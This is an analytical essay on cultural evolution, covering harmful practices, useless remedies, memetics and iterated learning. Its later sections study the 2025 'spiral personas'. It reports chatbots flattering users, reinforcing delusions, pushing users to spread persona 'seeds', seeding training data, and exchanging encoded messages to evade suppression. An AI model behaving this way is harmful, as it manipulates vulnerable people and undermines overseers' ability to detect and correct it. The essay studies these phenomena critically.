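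A harmful practice can spread only if learners prefer it and some of them learn it from people other than their parents. If learners have no preference for the practice, b is zero and any loss of children stops the spread. The same happens if all learning is from parents, because v is then 1. Premise 2(a) is a claim about b. If people dislike a practice because it hurts them, b is negative and the practice disappears.

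A preference of 10% is probably modest. McElreath and Henrich discuss hybrid corn, which Iowa farmers could buy from 1928 and nearly all of them used by 1941. It yielded about 20% more than older varieties, but in a simple model of farmers copying better results, it would have needed an advantage of about 50% to spread in those 13 years. Farmers responded more strongly than the difference in yield would suggest. If people preferred a harmful practice by 50% and learned half of what they knew from their parents, the practice could spread even if it reduced their number of children by up to half.

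The share of learning that comes from parents differs between societies. *The life history of learning* (Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman, 2019) cites a figure of about 80% for Aka hunter-gatherers, based on their own reports. In the illustration, a practice that Aka learners preferred by 10% could spread even if it left its carriers with up to 2.5% fewer children. The true share may be lower, since young Aka children spend only about 48% of their time within arm's reach of their parents and other adults. Children in neighbouring farming communities learn mostly from peers and other adults, and start doing so at a younger age than Aka children. Schools and mass media, through which one person can teach thousands, presumably lower the parents' share further.

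Published models include details that the illustration omits, such as people learning from different teachers at different ages. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes earlier work in which a practice that reduced fertility but improved survival could spread to the entire population under some patterns of learning but not others.

Even where parents teach very little, a practice spreads less if it stops its carriers from being seen or imitated, as early death or social stigma does. Suppose again that a tenth of learning is from parents and that learners prefer the practice by 10%. The practice can then survive the loss of most of its carriers' children. But it cannot spread if its carriers lose more than about 9% of the people who would otherwise have learned from them, even if it does not reduce how many children they have. The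 Shakers, a celibate American sect, could grow only by recruiting, and Boyd and Richerson mention them as a sect that failed to recruit enough followers.

### Remedies that spread because they fail

A practice can spread even if it keeps its carriers ill. People show a remedy to others mostly while they are ill, so a remedy that prolongs illness gives others more chances to copy it. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models this effect mathematically.

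In their model, sick people see others using a remedy and adopt it at a constant rate, regardless of how well it works. Tanaka and colleagues think this is realistic because an observer can seldom tell whether the user has the same illness, or would have recovered anyway. Users do judge the remedy by their own progress, and the more slowly they recover, the sooner they give it up. The cultural fitness of a remedy is the number of converts that one user makes, which is the rate at which the user converts others multiplied by the time spent demonstrating. In the simplest case, people fall ill only once and show the remedy only while ill, so that demonstrating ends with recovery, abandonment or death:

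converts per user = conversion rate ÷ (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate)

An effective remedy helps users recover sooner and makes them less likely to abandon it, and whether it spreads depends on the balance between these two effects. In Tanaka and colleagues' standard case, a sick user makes one convert a month and would recover in two months without treatment. Users of a useless remedy would abandon it after six months on average if they stayed ill that long. Allowing for both recovery and abandonment, a typical user demonstrates the useless remedy for about a month and a half and makes 1.5 converts.

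When a remedy doubles the speed of recovery, hardly anyone abandons it, but users recover after a month and convert slightly less than one person each, which is just too few to keep the remedy going. A harmful remedy that halves the speed of recovery would keep its users ill for four months, but most abandon it much earlier, and they too convert only about one person each. The useless remedy therefore spreads better than both.

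This result partly supports premise 2(a). Every patient in the model is free to stop using a remedy, which limits the spread of the harmful one but does not help the effective one enough. When people persist for longer, harmful remedies can spread the most. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that social norms favouring tradition can make people persist, as can remedies that take a lot of effort to learn. When people give up remedies readily, the ones that work have an advantage.

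Effective remedies also spread better if people keep demonstrating them after recovery, because getting well quickly then doesn't stop them from influencing others. Repeated illness helps too, since people who keep using a good remedy demonstrate it each time they fall ill. However, a treatment that prevents the illness from returning benefits less from this, because its users have fewer occasions to demonstrate it.

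Food meets these conditions much better than medicine does. Hunger returns every day, nobody gets over it without eating, and people soon abandon a way of finding food that leaves them hungry. Tanaka and colleagues think this may explain why people argue much more about alternative medicine than about alternative ways of preparing food.

Useless remedies are common. Tanaka and colleagues mention treating leprosy with a drink made from rotting snakes and syphilis by eating a vulture. Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because the products were unsafe or ineffective. For thousands of years, horse owners have treated lameness by burning the animal's leg, and many still do, although trials have shown that it does not help. Because the owner carries the practice, the horse that suffers from it cannot give it up.

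These examples do not show that any remedy spread because its users stayed ill for longer. Tanaka and colleagues did not fit their model to records of a real remedy, and they rely partly on ruling out other explanations. They argue that useless remedies can't be spreading through appeal alone, as a memeticist might suggest, because people would then have to prefer treatments that fail. That doesn't seem to follow, since a remedy could appeal because it is cheap, dramatic or consistent with people's religion. Tanaka and colleagues also doubt that prestige explains the spread in modern Western societies, where the medical profession has mostly opposed alternative treatments.

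The assumption that observers cannot recognise a good remedy matters most. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that if people strongly preferred remedies that worked for others, only effective ones would spread. People can ask a neighbour whether a treatment helped, but the answer is unreliable because most people recover from most illnesses anyway, and because believing in a treatment can make a patient feel better.

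### The case of small families

The best-known practice that reduces its carriers' genetic fitness is limiting family size. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes how, over the past 200 years, people of many religions, languages and economic systems have increasingly had around two children or fewer. Demographers call this change from large to small families the demographic transition. It is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because families shrank as societies grew richer and parents could afford to raise more children.

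Richerson and Boyd explain the spread of small families partly by prestige, in passages from their 2005 book that Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes. Modern economies reward managers, politicians and other professionals with high pay and status. People who postpone marriage and children to study and build a career are more likely to get these jobs. Others then imitate them and adopt the values that led them to have few children. This happens only because people learn so much outside the family. If children learned their values only from their parents, large families would pass on their preference for large families to more children.

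Prestige can spread values in this way because people are not very selective about what they imitate. Richerson and Boyd report a study in which people gave their views on student activism after hearing an expert's opinion, and were as likely to adopt the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism. The Amish and the Hutterites, two religious communities in North America, also fit the explanation. Many of them are well off but still have large families, which Richerson and Boyd attribute to customs that shut out outside influence.

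Other evidence supports social learning but not specifically the influence of prestige. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* notes that fertility varies widely between countries at the same level of development, so wealth alone cannot explain why it declines. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, summarises the usual account, in which high-status people adopt small families first and others learn from them through social networks and mass media. It adds that the poorest people may face financial, political and family obstacles to having smaller families. Fertility may therefore fall slowly among the poor even if they accept the small-family ideal.

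Several rival explanations don't depend on prestige. Where jobs reward education, parents may have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* describes this as a response to a trade-off that people perceive between having more children and investing in themselves and the children they have. Another possibility is that people evolved to want sex and status rather than a particular number of children, and that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. People in modern societies may also have fewer children because they have fewer relatives in their social circle, and relatives tend to encourage childbearing.

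Another proposal is that small families increase genetic fitness because a few well-off children eventually produce more descendants. Colleran reports that nobody has found evidence of this. Researchers who modelled it also found it extremely hard to create conditions in which families with few children outlasted those with many.

The remaining explanations are harder to tell apart because they often make similar predictions. Colleran suggests that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept fertility low. For example, the cost of schooling might have led some parents to have fewer children, and people who faced no such cost might then have imitated them. The decline is therefore strong evidence that a practice can become common while reducing genetic fitness, but weaker evidence that prestige made it common.

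Many people choose small families for their own health or to give each child more attention, so the fact that a practice leads people to have fewer children is not evidence that it harms their welfare. To show harm, we would need evidence that their lives go worse because they have fewer children, for example because they are lonely in old age. A useless remedy that delays proper treatment is a much clearer case of harm.

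A practice can also reduce people's welfare without reducing their genetic fitness. One that makes people anxious or lonely, but does not reduce the number of children they have, would count as harmless in the illustration above. If its carriers remain as visible as everyone else, even a slight preference for it is enough for it to spread. Natural selection on genes then does not prevent the harm, and unless a whole group fails because of it, the only protection is for people to notice what the practice is doing to them and stop.

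## Memes as self-interested replicators, and AI personas as a test

A remedy that keeps its users ill can spread without benefiting anyone. Dual-inheritance theorists explain such cases as a side effect of copying, which people evolved to do because it usually helped, but which spread some bad practices along with the good ones. Memeticists think these cases need no special explanation. In their view, practices persist because people copy them, and usefulness is only one reason people do. If they are right, premise 1 describes the normal condition of culture, and machines that copy well enough could keep the process going without people.

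### The replicator argument

Dawkins coined the term universal Darwinism for his claim that evolution follows wherever copying, variation and selection occur together. He also distinguished the replicator, the information that passes from copy to copy, from its vehicle, the body that carries it. Some of the genes in a rabbit that lives for a few years are millions of years old. Natural selection preserves genes that are good at reaching the next generation, and it favours the rabbit's health only as far as good health helps those genes get passed on.

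Memeticists apply the same reasoning to songs, recipes and religions, with people doing the copying. A catchy tune spreads because people keep humming it, even if it annoys them. Memes can also survive better in groups, which Blackmore calls memeplexes. If believers follow a religious doctrine of having many children and raising them in the faith, the religion's other doctrines spread too.

Memeticists cite the witch persecutions, which killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people, as an example of a practice that helped nobody. Historians had proposed several beneficiaries, including the clergy and the persecutors. But Blackmore reports that Hofhuis and Boudry found that the persecutors around Trier made no money, that the trials were slow and expensive, and that contemporaries described misery on all sides. Yet some beliefs about witches were well suited to producing more trials.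 For example, the belief that witches met in groups gave interrogators a reason to demand more names.

The case supports premise 1, but a dual-inheritance theorist can explain it too. If people believe warnings more readily than promises, as Fessler and colleagues argue, we would also expect false alarms about witches.

The two schools disagree about how far genes control culture. In 1981 the biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote that genes keep culture on a leash. Richerson and Boyd accept the leash but liken culture to a strong, clever dog. Blackmore rejects the leash. She thinks the earliest memes probably had to help their carriers survive and reproduce, but that fewer and fewer have done so as culture has sped up. She suggests that language began as a parasite that took up time, energy and brain power, and only later became useful to its hosts. Most theorists assume instead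 that it evolved because it helped early humans.

Evidence rarely favors one of these views over the other. For example, the calculation of how harmful a practice can be and still spread used b, the margin by which learners prefer the practice. A dual-inheritance theorist would explain b by how human minds evolved, and a memeticist by what makes the practice catchy, but the calculation gives the same result either way. The disagreement matters more for machines, because any constraint genes place on culture works through human tastes and learning habits that natural selection shaped, and a machine has no such history.

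### Blackmore's third replicator

In a 2008 lecture, which she recounts in *Tremes*, Blackmore proposed that digital information was becoming a third replicator, after genes and memes. She first called these replicators temes, short for technological memes, and later tremes. Her essay *Temes* defines them as digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She argues that one replicator has already given rise to another. Genes built animals, one of those animals began to imitate, and its imitations started a second kind of evolution. That second evolution has since produced computers, which could start a third.

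Blackmore's best example at the time was the search engine, which answers each query with a new combination of pages chosen by its own algorithm. She conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting. When a reader told her how the internet let him follow one idea to the next, she answered that this didn't yet count, because he was the one choosing. She thought the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar searching for their own purposes, whether or not they were conscious. She thought people might end up supplying the machines' energy, much as mitochondria, which were once free-living cells, came to supply energy to the larger cells they live in.

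This is an early, more abstract form of premise 3. An AI agent that searches the web, decides what is worth using and publishes the result fits her definition much better than a search engine did. It is less clear that the agent has purposes of its own, since people usually set its task and companies decide which models to keep running.

### Copying errors, units and missing tests

Richerson and Boyd deny that cultural variants are replicators, partly because people copy so inaccurately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that much of what looks like copying is people producing their own version of something they already know. A scribble copied from person to person soon becomes unrecognisable, but a slightly crooked five-pointed star survives because everyone knows what a star looks like and draws their own. Dawkins replied that such shared knowledge makes copying more accurate, since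 each person corrects the previous person's slips. Sperber's observation led to the theory of cultural attraction, which concerns how people reshape what they learn.

To tell the cases apart, Blackmore adopts the philosopher Maarten Boudry's distinction between evocation and extraction. In evocation, a message sets off something the receiver already had, as when one person's laugh makes another laugh. In extraction, the only one of the two that counts as replication, the receiver uses existing knowledge to work out something new, as when someone who knows all the words in a joke hears it for the first time.

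Critics also complain that culture does not come in units. The philosopher Mary Midgley wrote that thought is not granular. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, answers that a unit is the smallest element that replicates reliably and in large numbers, so both the four opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth and the whole symphony can be memes. Blackmore goes further and counts anything people imitate, whatever its size. This protects the concept from the objection, but if everything people copy is a meme by definition, no observation could show that memes do not exist. Anyone who wants to measure cultural fitness still has to decide what to count as a unit.

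Wilkins (2009), a former enthusiast whose first papers were on memetics, criticises the field in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines*. He agrees that culture evolves but thinks it can do so without replicators. Even pure DNA in a test tube does not copy itself; it needs a cell, and the cell needs an environment. In his view, evolution requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and that the parents cause this resemblance. Wearing a baseball cap backwards, one of Dawkins's examples, can pass from person to person without anyone specifying the angle. On this view, a "third replicator" would be just another new kind of thing that reproduces, as every new species is.

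This makes Blackmore's proposal less dramatic but does not undermine premise 3. Culture can evolve among machines if each version they pass on sufficiently resembles the last, whether or not anyone calls culture a replicator.

Edmonds and Chvaja both complained that memeticists tested too little, and memeticists have no comparably good answer to this. Blackmore replies to Chvaja that critics have worried about units more than memeticists have, which may be true but doesn't make up for the lack of tests.

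Digital copying answers the fidelity objection for files, since a copied file normally matches the original exactly. Blackmore adds that a factory or a server makes many copies from one master, so damage to one copy does not affect the rest. But a language model trained on an essay learns patterns from it and countless other texts, then writes something new rather than reproducing the essay. Even identical prompts can produce different results, depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. Selection also requires variation, which perfect copying does not produce. One commenter on a 2026 essay about AI parasites pointed out that copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, introduces no errors that could accumulate. Variation has to come from people who edit the text or models that rewrite it, which puts fidelity in doubt again.

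### When it pays a parasite to be mild

Memeticists often compare harmful memes to parasites, and biologists have a theory of when parasites become more or less harmful. Virulence is the harm that a parasite does to its host. A parasite needs its host's resources to multiply, but if it takes too much, the host dies before passing it on. In a simple model:

new hosts per host = transmission rate ÷ (recovery rate + death rate)

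This is Tanaka and colleagues' formula for remedies, with the abandonment rate left out. The table shows how the balance works for three invented strains of a parasite whose hosts recover at a rate of 0.1 per month. The more harmful strains multiply faster, which makes them more infectious, but they also kill more hosts. The last column shows what happens if the parasite survives in the soil, so that each dead host infects five more.

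| Strain | New infections per month | Death rate per month | New hosts, contact only | New hosts, contact and soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Severe | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

The severe strain does worst if the parasite spreads only by contact, because the parasite then needs living hosts who keep meeting others, and the severe strain kills its hosts too soon. It does best if the parasite can also spread from the soil.

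*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) adds that parasites which spread through lasting contact can even become helpful to their hosts, especially if they struggle to reach new ones. But when a parasite spreads through a vector (an intermediary that carries it), the host's illness may do little to stop the spread. A malaria patient too ill to get out of bed, for example, can still infect a mosquito. Other conditions also affect the outcome. When several parasites compete inside one host, for instance, those that take more from the host tend to win. Three parasitologists read the essay and found its parasitology broadly sensible.

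### The spiral personas of 2025

In spring 2025, many people began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Adele Lopez investigated, and published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that September. Lopez had set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic, but found a larger and more specific pattern in which chatbots adopted personas (characters with a name, a manner and apparent aims) that encouraged users to bring about more such personas. Lopez called them spiral personas because they often wrote about spirals, along with recursion and their own consciousness.

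She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit in May, often with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. By June, many users and their personas were running a project together. Some wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", longer records for restoring one particular persona. Others set up online communities, campaigned for AI rights, or wrote texts intended for the training data of future models. Some users eventually stopped writing, and the chatbot wrote almost everything posted from their accounts.

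Lopez did not think most of these people were psychotic. She considered many cases harmless but judged most to be parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of their own importance. Outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. The people affected had varied backgrounds, but heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible.

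Lopez gathered the cases by hand, reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She avoided using AI in case it distorted the results. This was a reasonable way to discover a pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern was. People chose whether to post, so the cases leave out those who talked to a persona privately and those who tried a seed and lost interest. She found only a few transcripts of how cases began, and had to infer the rest from what users wrote later.

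TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports her uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Her article gives a figure of about 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If every case had been a daily user, that would be one user in 19,000, but nobody knows how many cases went unseen.

Lopez also traced the vast majority of the cases to one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, although most large models could continue a persona once it existed. She suspected that an update on 27 March caused the increase, because cases began rising before OpenAI let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations on 10 April and before the notoriously flattering update of 28 April. The phenomenon declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. Because almost all the cases came from one product, it is difficult to separate the personas' effects from the product's.

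### The pattern as the parasite

Lopez thought of the persona as the active party. Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the parasite, or replicator, is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona is a symptom of a model having that pattern. Like a virus, the pattern cannot move or act by itself.

So a persona's intentions are a poor guide to its effects. A persona might sincerely want friendship and peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people. If users do more to help personas that seem to suffer, personas that express suffering will become more common, whether or not anything suffers. Douglas doesn't think this justifies ignoring what personas say, but would judge the pattern by what it does.

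Douglas identifies four routes by which such a pattern could spread, and expects different amounts of harm from each.

| Route | Biological counterpart | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A private relationship lasting weeks or months | Direct contact | Low, possibly a benefit, since a user in hospital stops chatting |
| Public promotion by the user | Vector | Higher, since the user only has to stay well enough to post |
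| Writings that enter the training data of later models | Environment | Highest, since the user no longer matters once the text is online |
| Messages between AI systems | Direct contact between machines | Unclear, since nothing selects against harm to people |

The second route fits biology imperfectly, because a user's breakdown can attract attention and so help the pattern spread. Some evidence suggests that the third is possible. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers online. Language models later told people seeking medical information that the condition was real. A text therefore doesn't need a large human audience to influence what models write.

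The fourth route is a small-scale version of premise 4. Without human carriers, there may be no limit on how harmful a pattern can be, but that is no reason to expect harmful patterns to do better than harmless ones. Douglas says it is unclear whether they would, and offers only the intuition that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals, in which the germs had evolved without depending on human hosts.

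Douglas also lists ways the comparison could fail. Patterns of text can mix much more freely than a parasite's genes, so distinct strains may never form. Language models can reason about how to spread something, which no parasite can do. Companies replace models every few months, and could wipe out a pattern along with the model it depends on.

### How the predictions have fared

*Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) contains four predictions, one of which includes a date. They are a rare attempt to make memetics testable.

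Douglas expected distinct strains to develop within about a year, each suited to its own route. For example, some would maintain long private relationships, while others would spread quickly on a particular website. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, with the same imagery and kinds of user, that would be evidence against strong selection. If particular personas often used several routes at once, that would suggest the parasite comparison is less useful.

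The available evidence counts against this prediction. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveyed the scene in mid-2026 and found variety, including apps that speak as the user's "higher self", imitations of famous gurus, and automated oracles. But people designed these products and sell subscriptions to them, and many have no apparent connection to the personas of 2025. The best-known one, the Architect, also combines several routes. It began as a free custom chatbot, spread through its creator's roughly 700,000 Instagram followers, moved to a paid streaming service, and now gives ritual instructions by phone to pilgrims at Stonehenge.

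The imagery has hardly diversified either. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) describes communities interested in AI sentience as converging on shared themes, with the spiral at the centre. A possible exception is Crustafarianism, which *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes as a religion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It uses lobsters and shells instead of spirals. It could be a strain suited to spreading between machines, but nothing indicates that it descends from the spiral personas, and lobsters are an obvious choice on a site named after moulting.

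Douglas allowed that the prediction might fail if the phenomenon stayed small, because there might be too few generations for strains to separate. That seems to have happened, so the failure is stronger evidence against parasitology as a useful way to predict these personas than against selection in principle.

The next prediction was that personas would converge on features that help them spread, such as wanting to continue existing, campaigning for AI rights and distributing seeds, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols would change more. The first half fits the findings of *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that propagate themselves among AI agents, which lists persistence and the model as a carrier among the recurring themes. But its list also includes resonance, waves, echoes and mirrors, so the supposedly arbitrary decoration has lasted as well. Douglas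 had conceded that the spiral might help the pattern spread. *Mind Viruses* takes up the same question, because these themes seem mostly unrelated to the content of the ideas being spread.

Douglas also expected that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months, using new symbols and less closely watched channels. Lopez had already seen personas exchange encoded messages in 2025. In 2026, Pollak found awakening prompts still circulating on Reddit, and one oracle app that had removed its wilder claims from its website. But the app's owners presumably made that change themselves, whereas Douglas predicted changes that arise through selection. Nobody has reported a clear case of such a change, but a well-disguised persona would be hard to find, so the prediction remains open.

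The last prediction was that there would be many mild cases of harm, a continuing number of severe ones, and fewer in between. Existing evidence can't test this, because the reported cases would show that pattern even if the prediction were false. Psychiatrists and journalists see the worst cases, enthusiasts describe the best, and people with moderate problems have little reason to tell anyone. Pollak, who studies AI-related delusions, writes that nobody yet has a systematic picture of how people use AI for spirituality or how it affects them.

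### An explanation without selection

Several readers of Lopez and Douglas thought the two had described an effect of training. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that vaguely spiritual nonsense is common in the text that models learn from, and that some users find it extremely engaging. If training rewards a model for pleasing users or keeping them talking, the model will learn to write such text when a conversation moves in that direction, and it might also learn to steer receptive users towards it. On this account, seeds and secret messages are borrowed from science fiction and make the conversation more exciting, but they explain little about why such conversations happen. The commenter's main evidence was that new cases seemed largely to stop when GPT-4o disappeared.

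The other half of this explanation is the user, who need not be gullible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. Such a user can still be misled. Suppose they think a theory is as likely to be true as false, and each fact in its favour doubles the odds. If the chatbot mentions five such facts and leaves out five equally strong ones against it, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and the user becomes about 97% confident. With all ten facts, the user would have ended at 50%.

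The paper also models a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, paired with a chatbot that states only facts. Severe spiralling is less common than with naive users, but it still increases as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic. For this informed user, the factual chatbot is more dangerous than one that invents things, apparently because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect.

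Real conversations contain similar exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that belief in AI sentience was a recurring theme. In one log, the user presented articles that contradicted the belief, but the chatbot dismissed them and said the user was in danger because of what they had discovered. Users did not need to get this belief from one another.

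Nostalgebraist, a commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, objected that the parasite comparison leaves out what users believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. It would be similarly unhelpful to describe Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, since Christians act as they do because they think its claims are true. Another commenter replied that the copying works the same way whether the claims are true or false. That is correct, but nostalgebraist's point was that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people find them convincing. Lopez answered that a host's good intentions do not make a parasite harmless.

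The timing of the cases favours the training explanation. A contagious idea usually starts with a few people and spreads as they reach others. A change to a model can affect many users at once, which is closer to what happened in April 2025. Lopez also found that users were upset to see others publish what they took to be their own private insights, and she concluded that the main themes had mostly arisen independently. If so, the themes had not spread from one user to another, and Boudry's term for this would be evocation. A commenter compared it to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold in a way they already could, so very little information passes between them.

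Low readership is also evidence against the personas having spread by public promotion. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no response. To spread this way, each case would have to produce more than one new case on average, which is hard if almost nobody reads the posts. A few very popular posts could still have caused most of the spread.

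Copying played some part. When Lopez tried several seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, about half produced a persona of the right kind. Training might explain why GPT-4o was so receptive, while copying explains how particular seeds reached people who would not otherwise have met a spiral persona. Douglas similarly expects deliberate design and selection to work together, as they do in religions. A lineage study could show how much copying contributes. If personas resemble the seed that started them more than they resemble other personas on the same model, the seed is passing something on. If they look alike regardless of seed, most of the pattern comes from the model. In Lopez's one small test of fidelity, several models translated a message that a persona had written in symbols, and their versions agreed only on a vague gist.

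The withdrawal of GPT-4o is also relevant to premise 4, because people still controlled the machines the personas ran on. OpenAI switched off the model on 7 August 2025, and the number of cases fell. But attached users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI could shut GPT-4o down because it was a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Douglas considers it fortunate that GPT-4o was closed and that most of the users involved lacked the skill to retrain an open model.

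## How people filter and reshape what they are told

Premise 2(a) relies on people to limit harm. In the models of useless remedies and catchy memes, they do this fairly passively, by either adopting what they come across or not. Some anthropologists and psychologists think people do much more, rebuilding what they learn to suit their own minds and checking what others tell them before accepting it. If they are right, a variant could move far from human concerns only by getting past a great many people who each alter it or doubt it.

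### Why retold songs become simpler

Sperber's theory of cultural attraction starts from how one person learns from another. A woman who hears a ballad at a wedding receives only sounds, not a copy of what was in the singer's head. She makes sense of them, remembers some of the ballad, and months later sings her own version. Nettle contrasts this with DNA replication, which copies useful and useless sequences equally well. People usually repeat things for some purpose other than copying them accurately, such as entertaining guests, and this often gives them a reason to make changes.

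People have similar minds, so they tend to change what they hear in the same direction. A singer who forgets an unusual interval replaces it with a more obvious one, and hardly anyone makes the opposite mistake. An attractor is a form that these changes lead towards. A simple song passes from singer to singer almost unchanged, while a complicated one loses a little complexity each time.

Nettle simulated this with 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five older ones. He measured each song's entropy, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note, and ran the simulation under three sets of assumptions:

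| Who attracts the most learners | What learners do to the song | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singers of simple songs | Reproduce it accurately on average | Songs become simpler |
| Nobody in particular | Simplify it slightly | Songs become simpler |
| Virtuosos with elaborate songs | Simplify it by more than the virtuosos' popularity adds | Songs become simpler |

The three graphs of average entropy look almost the same, but selection plays a different role in each. In the Price equation, selection explains the whole trend in the first row and none of it in the second. In the last row, it works against the trend but does not stop it.

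The virtuosos are the most encouraging case for anyone worried about premise 5, because people who repair practices as they learn them could outweigh a machine that keeps promoting harmful ones. But by the same arithmetic, people's habits could also undo selection for something good. The simulations also make historical evidence harder to interpret. If news becomes more sensational after a website starts recommending articles by algorithm, the algorithm may have selected sensational stories, or readers may have made ordinary stories sensational as they passed them on.

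Experiments can separate selection from reshaping. In a transmission chain, one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. Selection is impossible because everyone has exactly one successor. Nettle reports that the story often bears little relation to the original after a few steps, and that it changes in consistent directions. Such chains have also produced regular grammar, familiar musical rhythms and conventions of verse, without the experimenters obviously planting them. In another experiment, the public chose among computer-generated tunes, with no retelling, and their choices also moved the music towards forms common in human traditions. Both selection and reshaping are therefore strong enough to matter, though Nettle suspects that reshaping has the larger effect.

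### Where a chain of learners ends up

In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain leads if the learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is how likely it considers each possibility before seeing any evidence, and revises it according to how well each possibility explains the evidence.

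Suppose a community has two possible rules for dinner, serving either the eldest or the guest first. People follow their own rule at 80% of meals. Each child watches one meal and infers the rule. Before watching, children think the eldest-first rule is 80% likely, perhaps because it resembles other customs they know.

A child who sees the eldest served first becomes about 94% confident of that rule. For a child who sees the guest served first, the evidence favours the guest-first rule by four to one, but the prior favours the eldest-first rule by the same ratio, so the child ends up 50% confident of each. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who adopt each rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so half of the children who see the guest served first would adopt the guest-first rule and half the eldest-first rule.

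Now start the chain with someone who serves guests first. The chance that the first child adopts the eldest-first rule is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 94% ≈ 59%

The chance is 74% for the next child in the chain and 79% for the one after that. It settles at 80%, which is the children's prior. It would settle there whatever the founder's custom was, so the learners' expectations alone determine the long-run result. If each child watched three meals instead of one, only 32% would switch at the first step, so the custom would change more slowly, but the chance would still settle at 80%.

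This depends on how learners choose. Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners always pick the most probable option, the outcome depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the prior. With a prior of 85%, for example, one meal could not outweigh a child's expectations, and everyone would serve the eldest first from then on. With a prior of 75%, every child would follow the evidence, and the two rules would end up equally common. In an experiment reported in Kalish (2007), people passed a relationship between two quantities along a chain, and the chains did converge on what people were inclined to expect.

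The mathematics also assumes that learners' only evidence is what the previous person shows them. When learners can also get evidence from the world, chains settle on something that reflects both the world and the learners' expectations. Expectations therefore matter less for kayaks, which people can easily test, than for charms against malaria, which are hard to test.

The result is good news for human influence over culture, provided that people learn from people. If a machine introduced a strange idea once, people would gradually turn it into something more familiar as they passed it on. This might not happen if the machine taught every generation afresh, because it need not learn from the people it teaches. People's expectations would also protect them less as the machine gave them more evidence. If it always showed children guests being served first, and they treated it like any other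 teacher, half would still adopt the eldest-first rule after watching one meal, but only 20% would after two meals and about 6% after three.

### Checking the speaker and the message

In Boyd and Richerson's account of credulity, people copy what they cannot check, which seems to leave them open to anyone who wants to mislead them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication could not have lasted under those conditions. People learn from others whose interests rarely match their own exactly and who sometimes gain by deceiving them. If listeners had lost more from lies than they gained from true information, they would have done better to stop listening. They conclude that the ability to communicate must have evolved together with epistemic vigilance, a set of mental abilities for judging whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim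 is believable.

They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us and hardly notice that we are watching where they go, but we pay closer attention as soon as someone behaves oddly. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others most of the time.

Psychologists led by Daniel Gilbert had found evidence against this view. They gave people made-up statements about the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if the mind accepts everything first and rejects some of it later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna is. In a later experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", this automatic acceptance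 disappeared.

The weak record of mass persuasion is also easier to explain if people are vigilant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis which found that American campaign advertisements changed how people voted by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Campaigns spend enormous sums on professionally designed and tested messages, but most voters ignore them.

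People are probably credulous about some things and vigilant about others. An Aleut father has no motive to mislead his son about kayaks, but a voter who sees an advertisement knows who paid for it and already has opinions that conflict with it. Vigilance therefore supports premise 2(a) better for arguments that contradict people's beliefs than for habits they pick up from those they trust.

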